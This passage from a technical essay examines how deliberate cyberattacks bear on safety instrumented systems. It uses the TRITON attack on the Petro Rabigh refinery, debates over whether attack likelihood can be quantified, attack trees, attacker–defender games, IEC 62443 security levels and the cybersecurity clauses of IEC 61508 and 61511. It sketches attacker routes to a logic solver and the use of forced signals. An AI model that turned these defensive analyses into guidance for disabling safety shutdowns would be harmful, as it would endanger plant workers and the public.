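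A failed stop would not necessarily have led to a disaster. Trend Micro's *TRITON Wielding Its Trident* argues that mechanical safety devices limit the damage an attacker can do through a compromised controller. The dike on the Qatar reactor keeps its credit for the same reason. A relief valve can protect a vessel against excess pressure, but it would do little about hydrogen sulphide leaking from a pipe. The FBI and the Department of Justice do not describe what other safeguards these units had, so any estimate of the harm avoided would be largely guesswork.

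The people on site thought the danger was real. Aldossary remembers walking outside and wondering whether he should be breathing the air, because the refinery was still running and he could no longer trust its protection against hydrogen sulphide.

### What the attackers wanted

It is well established that the malware reached the controllers, that the refinery shut down twice and that the attackers tried to keep their access afterwards. The malware's capabilities are also fairly clear. The FBI concludes that it was designed to give attackers complete remote control of the SIS, and ICS-CERT found that it could read and change the controller's memory and run code there. The claim that anyone intended to cause an accident at Petro Rabigh is an inference.

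The main argument for that inference is that the attackers did more than they needed to do to stop production. FireEye, whose subsidiary Mandiant investigated the incident, reasoned that they already had a reliable foothold in the control system and could have disrupted or shut down the plant from there. Instead, they went on to compromise the SIS, as Silicon UK's *TRITON Attack Targeted Critical Infrastructure, Security Firm Says* reports. Disabling the stops is of little use to someone who only wants to interrupt production. StJohn-Green adds that the attack took so much time and skill that an adversary would be unlikely to attempt it except as a step towards something larger, such as a major accident.

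Both arguments seem sound, but people often draw a slightly stronger conclusion from them than they support. They show that the attackers wanted the ability to cause an accident, but not that they had decided to use it. A government might well want to hold that ability in reserve for a future conflict, and StJohn-Green himself thinks that some malicious actors do this. Mandiant's original statement, quoted by The Washington Times (2017), was suitably careful. The company had "moderate confidence" that the attacker was "developing the capability to cause physical damage" and had shut the plant down by accident.

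Prosecutors allege that the conspirators designed the malware to make the plant run unsafely while appearing to run normally, and they have charged Gladkikh with attempting to damage the facility. Their announcement mentions no direct evidence of intent, such as messages between the conspirators.

Someone responsible for a safety stop does not have to settle which motive the attackers had. Either one calls for a compromise that stays hidden until it is needed, and the PFD calculation is equally unsuited to both. The motive would matter a great deal for estimating how often accidents will follow, because a capability held in reserve may never be used, or may be used at many plants in the same week.

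### Since 2017

According to the Department of Justice, the group behind the attack researched similar refineries in the United States between February and July 2018 and tried unsuccessfully to break into the computers of the company that owned them. In 2019, FireEye reported that it had found the group at a second critical infrastructure facility, which is evidence of an intrusion but not of an attack on a safety system.

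The FBI warned in March 2022 that the institute was still targeting the energy sector. Its only example of an attack on a safety system was the one at Petro Rabigh, which it did not name. According to its notice, the malware was built for one model of controller and a narrow range of firmware versions, so it could not simply be reused elsewhere. But the FBI thought that someone could design a similar attack on other manufacturers' systems.

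Schneider Electric released a corrected version of the controller in June 2018, but the FBI noted almost four years later that older versions were still in use. Schneider Electric's *Triconex Models 3009/3009X MP, 4351B/4352B/4355X TCM, and 4610X UCM* (2021) disclosed further flaws in other Triconex modules that an attacker could use to reset a module. These disclosures are not evidence that the flaws were used in attacks. *If it is not (cyber) secure, it is not safe* (StJohn-Green and Wetherill, 2019) reports that at least one vendor has changed its guidance to advise customers against leaving the SIS permanently connected to the control network.

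There have probably been more compromises than the one well-documented case. StJohn-Green and Wetherill point out that some will have gone undetected, and that neither the attacker nor the victim has much reason to publicise the others. The Petro Rabigh attack would also have been missed if the August trip had affected only one controller and the engineers had blamed another mechanical failure.

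## Deciding whether an attack can be given a probability

An engineer who wants to include attackers in the calculation needs both q, the chance that an attacker has already disabled the stop when a demand comes, and the rate of successful attacks that create their own demand. The Saudi refinery is a single case, so it helps little in estimating either. Specialists disagree about whether anyone can estimate these numbers, and some think engineers should not try.

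### Ladkin's objection

The IEC's vocabulary of electrical terms defines risk as a combination of probability and severity. Ladkin rejects this definition for security in *The Notion of Security Risk*. He considers software with a vulnerability, a mechanism that lets the software enter a bad state and then cause harm. A safety engineer can treat the frequency of that state in ordinary use as a probability, but not if someone can force the software into it.

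Ladkin describes five levels that he thinks any such attack must pass through. He also proposes a slightly different scale for rating safety-related vulnerabilities, the means by which an attacker could cause a particular hazard. In both scales, an exploit is a working method of using the vulnerability.

| Level | Scale in the argument against probability | Scale for rating safety-related vulnerabilities |
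|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody knows of the vulnerability | Nobody knows of the vulnerability |
| 2 | Someone knows of it, but not which state triggers it | Someone knows of it, but no exploit exists |
| 3 | Someone knows the state, but not how to force the software into it | An exploit exists |
| 4 | An exploit exists | There is also a way to get the exploit into this system |
| 5 | The exploit is in the system | The exploit is in the system |

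On the scale in the middle column, the chance of harm keeps its ordinary value up to level 3. At level 4 it is far higher and depends on whether someone with a motive can get access, perhaps by deceiving the staff. At level 5 it depends only on whether someone is willing and able to trigger the exploit. Ladkin asks what probability an engineer could assign to an attack by someone who has just quarrelled with a lover and wants to do damage somewhere.

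He argues that motive and access are social facts and can change a great deal while the equipment stays the same, as when a firm dismisses someone who knows the passwords.

This is a strong argument against treating the chance of an attack as a property of the equipment. But an event with social causes can still have a probability. LOPA already uses a 0.1 probability that an operator will fail to close a valve, even though such failures depend on how tired operators are and how well the firm has trained them. That figure is usable because operators in many plants make similar slips, and they do not time them to defeat the analysis, as an attacker might time an attack.

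### Rating what is possible

Ladkin proposes replacing probability with a measure of how few obstacles remain, using the scale in the right-hand column. He separates external attacks, which use services the system already offers, from internal ones, which change the system itself. An external attack, such as flooding a network port, needs nothing installed, so level 3 is the highest it can reach. He also separates attacks that a person triggers from automatic ones, which run when the system reaches a certain state. He rates automatic attacks as the greater threat because nobody needs access at the time.

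The resulting record gives the highest level for external attacks, the highest level for internal attacks and the severity of the hazard. Suppose someone has published a way to change the program in the reactor's logic solver so that it ignores a high level, and the data link from the BPCS offers a way in. The internal part of the record would be "automatic, level 4", and the severity would be two or more deaths. If the link were the only way in, cutting it would lower the level to 3. The measure can therefore show the effect of an engineering change without anybody having to guess who might attack.

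The levels depend on what anyone knows, including attackers, who do not publish what they find. In May 2017 an assessor at the Saudi refinery could not have listed the two flaws in the controller's firmware, because Schneider Electric and the government analysts found them only after the attack. Ladkin suggests estimating how many unknown vulnerabilities a system contains, much as software engineers estimate undiscovered bugs, but an assessor could not tell from such a count which vulnerabilities an attacker has found.

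Ladkin also gives no rule for deciding which records are acceptable. A level 4 vulnerability that could injure one person and a level 2 vulnerability that could kill ten have no obvious ranking, and neither can go into a LOPA table beside the 0.01 for the dike.

### Bishop's narrower objection

Bishop agrees with Ladkin about consequences. To trace an attack through the causal diagram, Ladkin treats a chance event as something close to a yes-or-no event, which the attacker either causes or does not. For the reactor, setting "the BPCS shows a false level" to yes leaves only the stop function and the dike as protection.

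Bishop's doubts concern the causes. He claims that the likelihood of attacks is variable and hard to quantify. This is a weaker claim than Ladkin's, because an assessor could still estimate the likelihood, though the estimate would need a date and would become outdated. A λDU from a ten-year-old handbook may be off by a factor of two, while an attack estimate of the same age may predate the method an attacker would now use.

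### Effort in place of time

Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, took the opposite view, that probability was the right way to express uncertainty about attacks, provided it is understood as a degree of belief based on incomplete information. They wanted security to have measures like those that reliability engineers already had. The security ratings of the time, such as the levels in the US government's Orange Book, graded the safeguards that developers had built into a system but did not show how well it would resist attack in use.

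Reliability engineers count failures over time, but a system that nobody attacks can run indefinitely without a breach. Littlewood and colleagues therefore replaced time with the effort that the attacker spends. Effort includes money, working hours, skill and experience, and practice on another copy of the system counts too. If E is the effort needed for the next breach, the security function is

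R(e) = P(E > e)

which is the probability that the system still holds after an attacker has spent effort e. If the attacker's chance of success per day never changes, R(e) = exp(−e/m), where m is the mean effort to a breach. This is the counterpart of a constant failure rate.

Suppose m is 200 working days for the reactor's logic solver. An attacker who spends 20 days succeeds with probability 0.095, and one who spends 200 days with probability 0.63. Neither figure depends on whether anyone will attack. To get a yearly probability, the engineer needs a second model, of how much effort attackers will spend each year. Littlewood and colleagues left that model out because it is hard to obtain and differs between environments, and because they thought resistance to a given effort was more naturally a property of the system. Separating the two models answers much of Ladkin's objection, because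 motive affects only the second.

The shape of R(e) is harder to settle. Attackers probably try their most promising ideas first, which should lower their success rate over time, but they also learn from their failures, which should raise it. Littlewood and colleagues thought these effects might cancel out, but they did not know. They also did not know whether a thousand attackers who each spend a day are as dangerous as one who spends a thousand days, as the simple formula assumes. They described the work as tentative and said they were far from being able to assign numbers to particular systems.

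Even with the simple formula, high security would be very hard to demonstrate. For the logic solver to have a 99% chance of withstanding 20 days of attack, m would have to be about 2,000 working days, or eight years of one person's work. Testers would have to spend about 6,000 days without a breach to claim this with 95% confidence. Littlewood and colleagues recommended starting with systems that need only modest security, because only those are breached often enough to study.

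### An experiment with student attackers

They also suggested having "tame" attackers try to break into a real system. *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993) described a pilot experiment at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, whose main aim was to find out whether such an experiment was feasible. The system consisted of 22 Unix workstations and a shared file server, which other people were using for their normal work. The researchers planned for 10 to 15 attackers and chose final-year computer engineering students who also worked with computers in their spare time. The students had ordinary user accounts and physical access to the workstations but not the server. The researchers planted no weaknesses. They monitored the system and required the students to report what they did, observed and intended.

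The group went on to collect more data. According to *An Empirical Model of the Security Intrusion Process* (1996), undergraduates attacked a distributed computer system while the researchers recorded their activities continuously. Jonsson and Olovsson developed the results in *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (1997), and suggested that attackers go through three phases:

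- In the learning phase, breaches are rare and mostly a matter of luck.
- In the standard attack phase, the chance of a breach is considerably higher.
- In the innovative phase, when attackers presumably have to invent methods of their own, the chance falls again.

The breaches in the standard phase were statistically equivalent, and the times between them seemed to follow an exponential distribution. Failure times for a component with a constant failure rate follow the same distribution, so the researchers concluded that the usual reliability methods might apply.

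This is evidence that attacks can behave like random failures under favourable conditions. The researchers had invited the students to attack, so the data measure how quickly breaches follow once somebody is trying, not how often somebody will try. The refinery's attackers also do not fit the standard phase, because they wrote software for one model of safety controller. That is innovative work, and breaches were rarer in the innovative phase of the experiment.

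### Attack trees with assigned probabilities

When analysts have no experimental data, they often draw an attack tree and assign the probabilities themselves, as Tantawy and colleagues did for parts of Cyber LOPA. An attack tree works like a fault tree, with the attacker's goal at the top and the steps towards it below. The analyst multiplies the probabilities if the attacker needs every step, and combines them as alternatives if any one route is enough.

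Suppose that the goal is to block the reactor's overflow stop, and that the logic solver accepts a new program only when its key is in the program position, as at the refinery. The tree has two routes, with probabilities invented for this example:

- **Data link.** The attacker takes over the BPCS (0.5) and crosses the link to the logic solver (0.2), which gives 0.10.
- **Engineering laptop.** The attacker takes over the laptop that staff use to program the logic solver (0.2) and finds the key in the program position (0.25), which gives 0.05.

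An attacker who tries both routes succeeds with probability 1 − 0.90 × 0.95, or 0.145, while one who tries only the better route succeeds with probability 0.10. Which figure is right depends on what the attacker does after a failure, which the tree does not show.

### The product formula and its critics

Many risk methods use the result of such a tree to calculate risk as threat times vulnerability times consequence. Threat is the probability or frequency of an attack, and vulnerability is the probability that it succeeds. CISA's *Risk Analysis and Management for Critical Asset Protection (RAMCAP)* describes a method of this kind for owners of US infrastructure. *Designing Control and Protection Systems with Regard to Integrated Functional Safety* (Śliwiński and Piesik, 2021) applies the formula to industrial safety. It calculates the risk from deliberate acts as frequency times vulnerability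 times consequence, and adds this to the usual risk from hardware, where the PFD replaces vulnerability.

Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, criticised the formula because its three numbers are subjective and ambiguous, the risks calculated from them do not add up properly across targets, and the scores do not show how to divide a budget among defences. The formula also ignores correlations between its terms, which matter for the laptop route. If the attacker can see the key's position, perhaps through the alarm that reports it, the sensible plan is to wait until someone turns the key. The laptop route then succeeds with probability 0.2 instead of 0.05, because the attacker strikes only when the stop is vulnerable.

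Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, add that publishing an estimate can make it wrong. If experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood, an attacker who has seen the list may avoid the top two because the defenders will have prepared for them, and the bottom two because they seem unlikely to work. The middle attack then becomes the most likely. Another attacker might choose whichever attack the experts rated most likely to succeed, in which case a random ranking would have predicted the attack just as well.

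They also show how averaging over different kinds of attacker can reverse a ranking of attacks. In their invented data, attacks of type A succeeded 46% of the time and attacks of type B only 11%, so a defender would naturally guard against A. But skilled attackers succeeded in 50% of A attacks and 91% of B attacks, and unskilled attackers in 5% and 10%. B was easier for both groups, and looked harder only because nearly all the B attacks came from unskilled attackers.

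Ezell and colleagues had defended the formula by arguing that every probability, whether of an earthquake or a terrorist attack, depends on what the analyst currently knows, so the two do not differ fundamentally. This seems right as a point about probability. Brown and Cox object that the attacker acts on what the attacker knows, and in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) they add that the defender's estimates cannot include knowledge the defender lacks. The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) accepted threat, vulnerability and consequence as a suitable way to break down risk, but it described risk as a function of the three, which need not be their product.

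### Assuming the attacker's best response

Cox recommends modelling the attacker's choice instead of guessing its probability. The defender works out how the attacker would respond to each possible defence, then picks the defence that leaves the attacker's best option as poor as possible. Game theorists call this a leader–follower game, because the defender moves first and the attacker sees the move.

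In the next table, the plant can spend its whole budget on the data link, its whole budget on the laptop, or some on each. The second and third columns give the probability that an attack succeeds by each route. The fourth column assumes 80% of attackers use the link and 20% the laptop, whatever the plant does. The last two columns assume the attacker takes the best remaining route, either at once or after waiting for someone to turn the key.

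| Defence | Link | Laptop | Fixed 80/20 split | Best route, attacks at once | Best route, waits for the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.090 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| All on the link | 0.01 | 0.05 | **0.018** | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| All on the laptop | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.081 | 0.10 | **0.10** |
| Some on each | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.038 | **0.04** | 0.12 |

The best defence, marked in bold, differs under each assumption. Under the fixed split, the plant does best to spend everything on the link, with a predicted attack success rate of 0.018. However, an attacker who switches to the laptop would then succeed with probability 0.05. If the attacker can switch, the plant does best to divide the money. If the attacker can also wait, it does best to spend it all on the laptop. The comparison also suggests that keeping the key out of the program position would be a cheaper measure.

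Brown and Cox give a larger example of the same effect. An attacker can carry out one of two plans, A with a 30% chance of success or B with a 60% chance. The defender can guard heavily against one plan, which cuts the deaths from a successful attack from 1 million to 100,000, or lightly against both, which cuts them to 200,000. If the attacker always chose B, guarding only against B would save more lives. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work, and switches to A if it would not, guarding against both saves 576,000 lives on average (0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000), compared with 540,000 (0.6 × 900,000) for guarding only against B.

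The conclusion depends on how much the attacker can learn. If the attacker's research could only move B's chance to 40% or 80%, and A's to 25% or 35%, the attacker would always choose B, and the defender would be right to guard only against B. When the defender does not know what the attacker can learn, Brown and Cox recommend listing the possible sets of probabilities and choosing the defence whose worst expected loss is smallest.

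This approach removes the need to predict which route an attacker will take. The engineer still has to estimate how likely each route is to succeed, and can compare only the routes someone has thought of. The figures also apply only if somebody attacks. A game of this kind can help the plant decide where to spend its money, but it does not give the accident frequency that LOPA requires.

### Security levels in IEC 62443

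IEC 62443, a series of standards on the security of industrial control systems, describes the attacker whom the plant intends to resist. Śliwiński and Piesik summarise its four security levels:

| Security level | Protection against |
|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or coincidental violation |
| 2 | Intentional violation by simple means, with low resources, generic skills and low motivation |
| 3 | Intentional violation by sophisticated means, with moderate resources, system-specific skills and moderate motivation |
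| 4 | Intentional violation by sophisticated means, with extended resources, system-specific skills and high motivation |

A plant divides its equipment into zones and rates each zone on seven requirements, which cover identifying users, controlling what users may do, system integrity, data confidentiality, restricted data flow, timely response to events and availability. The reactor's SIS zone might need level 3 for integrity but only level 1 for confidentiality, because reading the liquid level does not let an outsider make the vessel overflow.

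The definition includes motivation, so it still depends on Ladkin's social facts. But choosing level 3 means assuming what kind of attacker the stop should withstand, and a plant can do that without predicting whether such an attacker will come. The refinery's attackers had system-specific skills and, if the US Treasury is right, the backing of a state institute, which puts them at level 3 at least and probably at level 4.

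People tend to bring probability back in when they have to choose the level. Śliwiński and Piesik use a matrix that combines the severity of the consequences with the probability or frequency of a cyberattack. For a catastrophic accident, it gives level 2 if an attack is unlikely, level 3 if the likelihood is medium and level 4 if it is high. An engineer who thinks such likelihoods are guesswork could choose the level from the severity alone, but would then spend more on plants that nobody would bother to attack.

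Security levels are also numbered like SILs, which can mislead readers into comparing them. SIL 3 corresponds to a band of failure probabilities, but security level 3 does not. Like the Orange Book ratings, it grades safeguards without measuring how long they would hold. Śliwiński and Piesik suggest that weak security may call for a higher SIL, unless the plant improves its security instead. Only better security deals with the cause, since better hardware leaves q unchanged.

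### Whether attack rates are stable

The probabilistic approach would be easier to justify if attacks arrived at a steady rate. Engineers usually represent a steady rate with a Poisson process, in which the time since the last event has no effect on when the next one comes. In *A Large-Scale Study of the Time Required to Compromise a Computer System*, Holm tested this model on all the intrusions detected on more than 260,000 computers over almost three years and found that it fitted poorly. A log-normal distribution, which allows for many short gaps and a few very long ones, fitted the time between intrusions significantly better. A Pareto distribution, which has an even longer tail, fitted the time to the first intrusion better.

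Under a Pareto distribution, the longer a computer has gone without an intrusion, the lower the chance of a first one in the next month. This could be because attackers give up on hard targets, as Littlewood and colleagues expected, or because badly protected computers are compromised early and those that remain are better protected. Holm also found signs that each successful intrusion shortened the time to the next. A constant rate would therefore underestimate the danger to a plant that has already had an intruder.

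This is compatible with the Chalmers result, because the students attacked one system with mostly standard methods, while Holm's records mix many attackers and many computers. But it suggests that the exponential pattern disappears outside the laboratory. *Quantified Security is a Weak Hypothesis* (2009), Verendel's survey of work on quantifying security from 1981 to 2008, found the validity of most methods "still strikingly unclear".

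Attacks on safety systems are so rare that the shape of the distribution hardly matters yet. Suppose 10,000 plants like the refinery had each run for ten years, with one known attack among them. The estimated rate would be one attack per 100,000 plant-years, with a 95% interval from one in about 4 million to one in about 18,000. The ends of that interval differ by a factor of more than 200 because of chance alone. Unnoticed attacks would raise the estimate, as would a change such as a war or the sale of an exploit.

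### What an assessor can write for the reactor stop

The approaches lead to different entries in the safety file for the overflow stop. The figures are the illustrative ones used in this section and the reactor case.

| Approach | Possible entry for the stop | What the assessor still has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Ladkin | Internal attack, automatic, level 4; two or more deaths | A rule for what is acceptable |
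| Bishop | With the BPCS in an intruder's hands, only the stop and the dike remain; likelihood estimated on a stated date | A review whenever new methods appear |
| Littlewood and colleagues | An attacker who spends 20 days succeeds with probability 0.095 | Tests on this logic solver |
| Attack tree and product formula | A number of accidents a year due to attacks | Nearly all the probabilities |
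| Best response | The attacker's best route succeeds with probability 0.04 after the planned spending | A complete list of routes |
| IEC 62443 | The SIS zone meets security level 3 | Reasons for choosing level 3 |

Most of these entries are compatible. A reasonable file would give the PFD for random faults, the security level the stop is meant to meet, and the routes an attacker at that level could take, with their success probabilities marked as judgements. It would still lack an attack frequency, although IEC 61511 asks for the likelihood of security events.

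The assessor can avoid inventing an attack frequency or estimating the attacker's skill by working backwards from the target of one accident in a million years. If an intruder in the BPCS shows the operators a false level and always disables the stop, only the dike is left, and it fails one time in 100. To meet the target, such attacks could happen at most once in 10,000 years, even if nothing else ever caused an overflow. That allows a 0.2% chance of one attack over a plant life of 20 years.

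The owner can then judge whether attacks on this plant are that rare. One known attack in 100,000 plant-years would seem to satisfy the limit, since even the upper end of the interval, one in 18,000, is below it. But if three more attacks had gone unnoticed, the upper end would rise to about one in 9,800, just over the limit. The comparison also holds only if the plant is no more attractive to attackers than average, and an instrument engineer has no special knowledge of that. The file should name whoever makes the judgement and give the date.

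## What IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 ask about attackers

The safety file for the overflow stop must also satisfy an assessor who checks it against each clause of the standards. IEC 61508 mostly recommends that engineers analyse attacks, while IEC 61511 requires them to. In an IEC standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation, and a project can depart from a recommendation and still comply.

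### IEC 61508, 2010 edition

Attackers first come up in the hazard analysis, before anyone has chosen a SIL. Ladkin's book chapter *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* collects the relevant clauses. Clause 7.4.2.3 requires the team to determine the hazards under all reasonably foreseeable circumstances, including faults, misuse and "malevolent or unauthorised action". If the team finds that an attack is reasonably foreseeable, it should carry out a security threats analysis. If that analysis identifies threats, clause 7.5.2.2 recommends a vulnerability analysis to specify security requirements. IEC refers to IEC 62443 for guidance on both analyses.

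Everything after the first step depends on whether the team judges an attack reasonably foreseeable. In 2010 a team could defend the view that an attack on a safety controller was not foreseeable, because nobody had reported one. Since the attack on the Saudi refinery, that view has been hard to defend for any SIS with a network connection. It may still be reasonable for a hard-wired stop in a locked room, where only staff could tamper with the equipment.

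The SIL does not count forged stops, but a note to clause 7.4.2.3 is relevant to them. It recommends considering whether a stop triggered by a real demand or a spurious action could itself create a hazard. For example, if one of the reactor's stop functions also closed the coolant valve, a forged stop could lead to the meltdown in the hazard study. A team that follows the note would look for this. A forged stop that only interrupts production would remain outside the analysis, because IEC defines harm as injury, or damage to health, property, or the environment.

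The later parts of IEC 61508 add little on security. Part 2, on the design of systems and hardware, has no clause on it. Part 3, on software, requires component makers to provide a safety manual with details of any security measures they have taken against listed threats, but a maker that has taken none still meets this requirement.

### IEC 61511, 2016 edition

A plant that follows the process-industry standard has firmer duties:

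| Clause | What the plant must do |
|---|---|
| 8.2.4 | Assess the security risks to the SIS |
| 11.2.12 | Design the SIS with the necessary resilience against the identified risks |
| 11.7.3.2 | Protect access to the program, voting, diagnostics, bypasses and alarm settings |
| 11.7.3.4 | Switch read-write access on or off only through a controlled process, with measures such as authentication |
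| 11.8.6 | Force signals on a working SIS only under procedures and access security, and announce it or raise an alarm |
| 12.4.2 | Document how the SIS keeps its communications correct and secure, if the safety requirements specification calls for this |

The assessment under clause 8.2.4 must list the devices it covers, such as the SIS, the BPCS and anything else connected to the SIS. It must also describe the threats, their likelihood and possible consequences, and the measures taken against them, and determine what further risk reduction the plant needs. It covers human error as well as deliberate attacks, and every phase from design to maintenance. For the Qatar reactor, the list of devices should include the data link, the laptop used to program the logic solver and any computer that can configure the level sensor remotely, like those that SRI International tested.

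The clause requires a description of likelihood, a figure that Ladkin thinks nobody can supply for an attack, but it prescribes no method, number or threshold. The entry suggested earlier for the overflow stop sets a limit of one successful attack in 10,000 years and includes a dated judgement that attacks are rarer. That seems to satisfy the wording, although an assessor who expects a calculated frequency might object.

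The notes to the clause allow the duty to rest with the plant's owner instead of the supplier, because the owner usually controls the conditions around the SIS. This makes sense for network connections, which a supplier cannot foresee, but works badly for flaws inside the controller, such as the two in the refinery's firmware, which an owner has little chance of finding. Another note lets one assessment cover anything from a single stop function to every SIS in a company, so a company-wide assessment may well comply without mentioning the data link on one reactor.

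Clause 11.2.12 requires the design to address the risks the assessment identified, so a thorough assessment creates more design work than a careless one. The people who write the assessment often have to pay for that work, which gives them a reason to identify few risks. An assessor should therefore review the list of threats before asking whether the design resists them.

### Bypasses and forced signals

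The rules on bypasses and forcing predate most concern about attackers, but they cover functions an attacker would want to use. A bypass disables part of a stop so that technicians can work on it while the plant runs. Forcing replaces a real signal with a fixed value. If a technician forces the level reading to half full during a repair and forgets to remove the forced value, the stop will never act. An intruder with access to the same menu could force the reading deliberately.

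Clause 11.7.3.2 therefore requires access protection for these functions, and recommends installing bypasses so that they do not disable alarms or manual shutdown. Clause 11.8.6 bans forcing on a working SIS without procedures and access security, and requires an announcement or an alarm. Such an alarm helps only if someone acts on it, and operators at the refinery cleared the alarm about the controllers' keys every day.

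These rules also send every legitimate change through the engineering interface, making it the obvious target. The refinery's intruders used stolen administrator passwords to reach an engineering workstation, so a password check would not have stopped them. Clause 11.7.3.4 does not require a second person's approval for a change, or a physical switch that someone must turn at the site, though a plant could add both.

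IEC 61511-2, the guidance part of the standard, gives an example of a plant with more specific measures. The plant approves access in writing, trains people before they get it, labels the SIS devices in a distinctive colour and locks the SIS and the BPCS in separate cabinets. It uses a different technology for each system, restricts when anyone may connect the maintenance interface, and records who changed the program. Neither system connects to the internet or a phone line.

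Most of these measures would hinder a careless employee or a casual intruder. The ban on outside connections would do the most against a remote attacker, but it conflicts with oil companies' wish to send data ashore from every system. The record of changes is useful after an attack made with the normal programming software, but it could easily miss malware that changes the controller's memory directly, as the refinery's attackers tried to do.

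The notes to clauses 8.2.4 and 11.2.12 refer to IEC 62443 and ISA TR84.00.09, a technical report on cybersecurity and functional safety, for further detail. ISA first issued that report in 2013 and has since revised it. Because the references are in notes, a plant can comply without following either document.

### What the clauses do not change

None of these clauses changes the formula for the PFD, the failure rates and β that go into it, or the bands that define the four SILs. Two plants that install the same level sensor, logic solver and valve and test them every five months therefore calculate the same PFD, even if one connects its logic solver to the office network and the other leaves it isolated. With the figures used earlier for the Qatar reactor, and a logic solver that contributes 10⁻⁴, that PFD is 0.0078, and both plants claim SIL 2.

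If the first plant had no security risk assessment, an assessor could reject its claim, because clause 8.2.4 requires one. But the assessor has no rule for lowering the rating to SIL 1 because of the network connection. A plant therefore either passes or fails on security, and one that barely passes is assigned the same failure probability as one that passes easily.

Under IEC 61508, a maker may treat the target failure probability as achieved once its project has met all the requirements. The threats analysis and the vulnerability analysis are only recommendations, so a project can meet that condition without doing either. The maker of a SIL 3 controller could consider malevolent action, judge it not reasonably foreseeable and record nothing more.

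Clause 8.2.4 calls for any additional risk reduction needed, but hardware with a higher SIL would rarely provide it because such hardware does not lower q.

### The third edition of IEC 61508

The 2025 voting draft of Part 1 of IEC 61508, prepared for the third edition, requires engineers to consider malevolent and unauthorised actions during the hazard and risk analysis, for all relevant phases of the safety system's life. It contains no other requirements on malevolent action. It does not cover precautions to keep unauthorised people from damaging a safety system, or security policies and services, and refers readers to IEC 62443 and the ISO/IEC 27000 series.

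One sentence in the draft's scope goes further, calling it "essential that measures be taken" throughout the life of the system to protect functional safety if a cybersecurity assessment has identified a reasonably foreseeable risk. The sentence does not use "shall" or describe the measures. It may not be in the final text, because the summary of that text that IEC has circulated to catalogues repeats the limits on scope but omits it. The summary also replaces "cybersecurity risk" with "security risk", a wider phrase that would include physical tampering by an intruder.

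The revision improves the calculation for ordinary faults. For Part 6, IEC lists guidance on estimating failure rates from field data with confidence intervals, new methods for estimating β for redundant circuits and complex semiconductors, and corrections to the formulas. For Part 2, IEC (2026) lists new requirements on common-cause failures and on diagnostics. These changes address real weaknesses, since field data suggest that designers have been using β values that are too low. But a better estimate of how often salt water disables two sensors does not show how often an intruder will. Part 5, which illustrates methods for choosing a SIL, has the same limit on malevolent action, according to IEC (2026).

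As of early October 2026, the third edition is still a draft. National committees had until 9 May 2025 to vote on the 2025 text. IEC registered the final draft of Part 2 on 29 May 2026 and that of Part 3 on 1 June. The vote on the final draft of Part 1 closes on 13 November. National committees can approve or reject a final draft but cannot change its technical content.

Part 1 was planned for publication on 7 September 2026, but that date has passed. *Standards Development*, a page from the 61508 Association, a British industry group whose members help to revise the standard, gives early 2027 as the expected date. Until then, assessors have to work from the 2010 edition, and IEC warns against using the voting draft for reference.

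### Safety inside a protected environment

IEC 61508 covers the reliability of a safety shutdown, and IEC 62443 covers the security of the control systems around it. IEC TR 63069, *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2019), explains how to apply both series to the same plant. Because it is a technical report, it gives guidance and contains no requirements.

The report's central idea is a security environment, an area protected by security measures in which the safety functions operate. Security engineers build and maintain the protection. Safety engineers then assume the protection works and evaluate the safety functions with the same failure rates and formulas as before.

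This assumption sets q to zero in the earlier formula, total PFD ≈ PFD + q. On the Qatar reactor, ordinary faults leave room for a q of only about 0.001 within the permitted PFD, so security measures have to keep the chance that an attacker has already disabled the stop below about one in 1,000.

The security engineers will normally report that the SIS zone meets, for example, security level 3. A security level has no associated probability, so the safety engineers cannot tell from it whether q is below 0.001. Both teams can do their work correctly without anyone comparing the results. The safety file should at least state the assumption, and the limit of 0.001 it implies, next to the PFD.

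The report also recommends that the safety and security teams cooperate throughout a system's life and analyse trade-offs between their measures. For example, locking an account after three wrong passwords hinders an intruder but could also shut out an operator who urgently needs to act, so the two teams may disagree about whether to do it.

### Whether to keep the two disciplines apart

There are good reasons to keep security separate from the SIL. A plant may leave a validated stop unchanged for ten years, while a security team has to respond whenever someone publishes a new way to attack its equipment. If each new attack changed the SIL, the plant would have to reopen its safety file every time. The PFD is also based on failure rates from thousands of devices. Adding a guessed attack probability would produce a total that depends mostly on the guess but looks as well founded as the data.

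Another reason to leave the details to specialists is that other engineers may lack competence in cybersecurity. In *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, a message to the safety engineers' mailing list where he also debated Bishop, Ladkin (2022) described cybersecurity as a universal threat that engineers who are not computer scientists know only superficially. However, he offered this to explain why the standards are in such a mess.

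Ladkin's main criticism is that the existing clauses do not prevent well-known weaknesses. His book chapter lists the weaknesses that Chatham House, a London research institute, found at nuclear power plants in 2015. He claims that the measures in the two standards would not eliminate any of them, but leaves the proof to the reader. To test this claim, the table applies the clauses of IEC 61511, the stricter of the two standards, to five of the weaknesses.

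| Weakness | Effect of the clauses in IEC 61511 |
|---|---|
| Staff charge phones from USB ports in the control room | No clause forbids it, though a risk assessment might identify it |
| A contractor's infected computer connects remotely for maintenance | The contractor has permission, so access control lets the computer in |
| Bought equipment keeps its factory password | The plant must protect access, but no clause mentions factory passwords |
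| The network has undocumented internet connections | The assessment must list devices connected to the SIS, which might reveal them |
| A software update contains malware | Change control will probably approve the update as genuine |

Ladkin is right that none of these clauses is enough to eliminate the weakness. His criticism fits IEC 61508, which requires no specific security action, better than it fits IEC 61511. A competent team that did the clause 8.2.4 assessment would probably find most of the five, and clause 11.2.12 would then require the design to resist them. The examples also come from nuclear plants, which have their own sector standard. IEC 61511 is weak because it depends on the team's competence and gives the assessor few fixed points to check.

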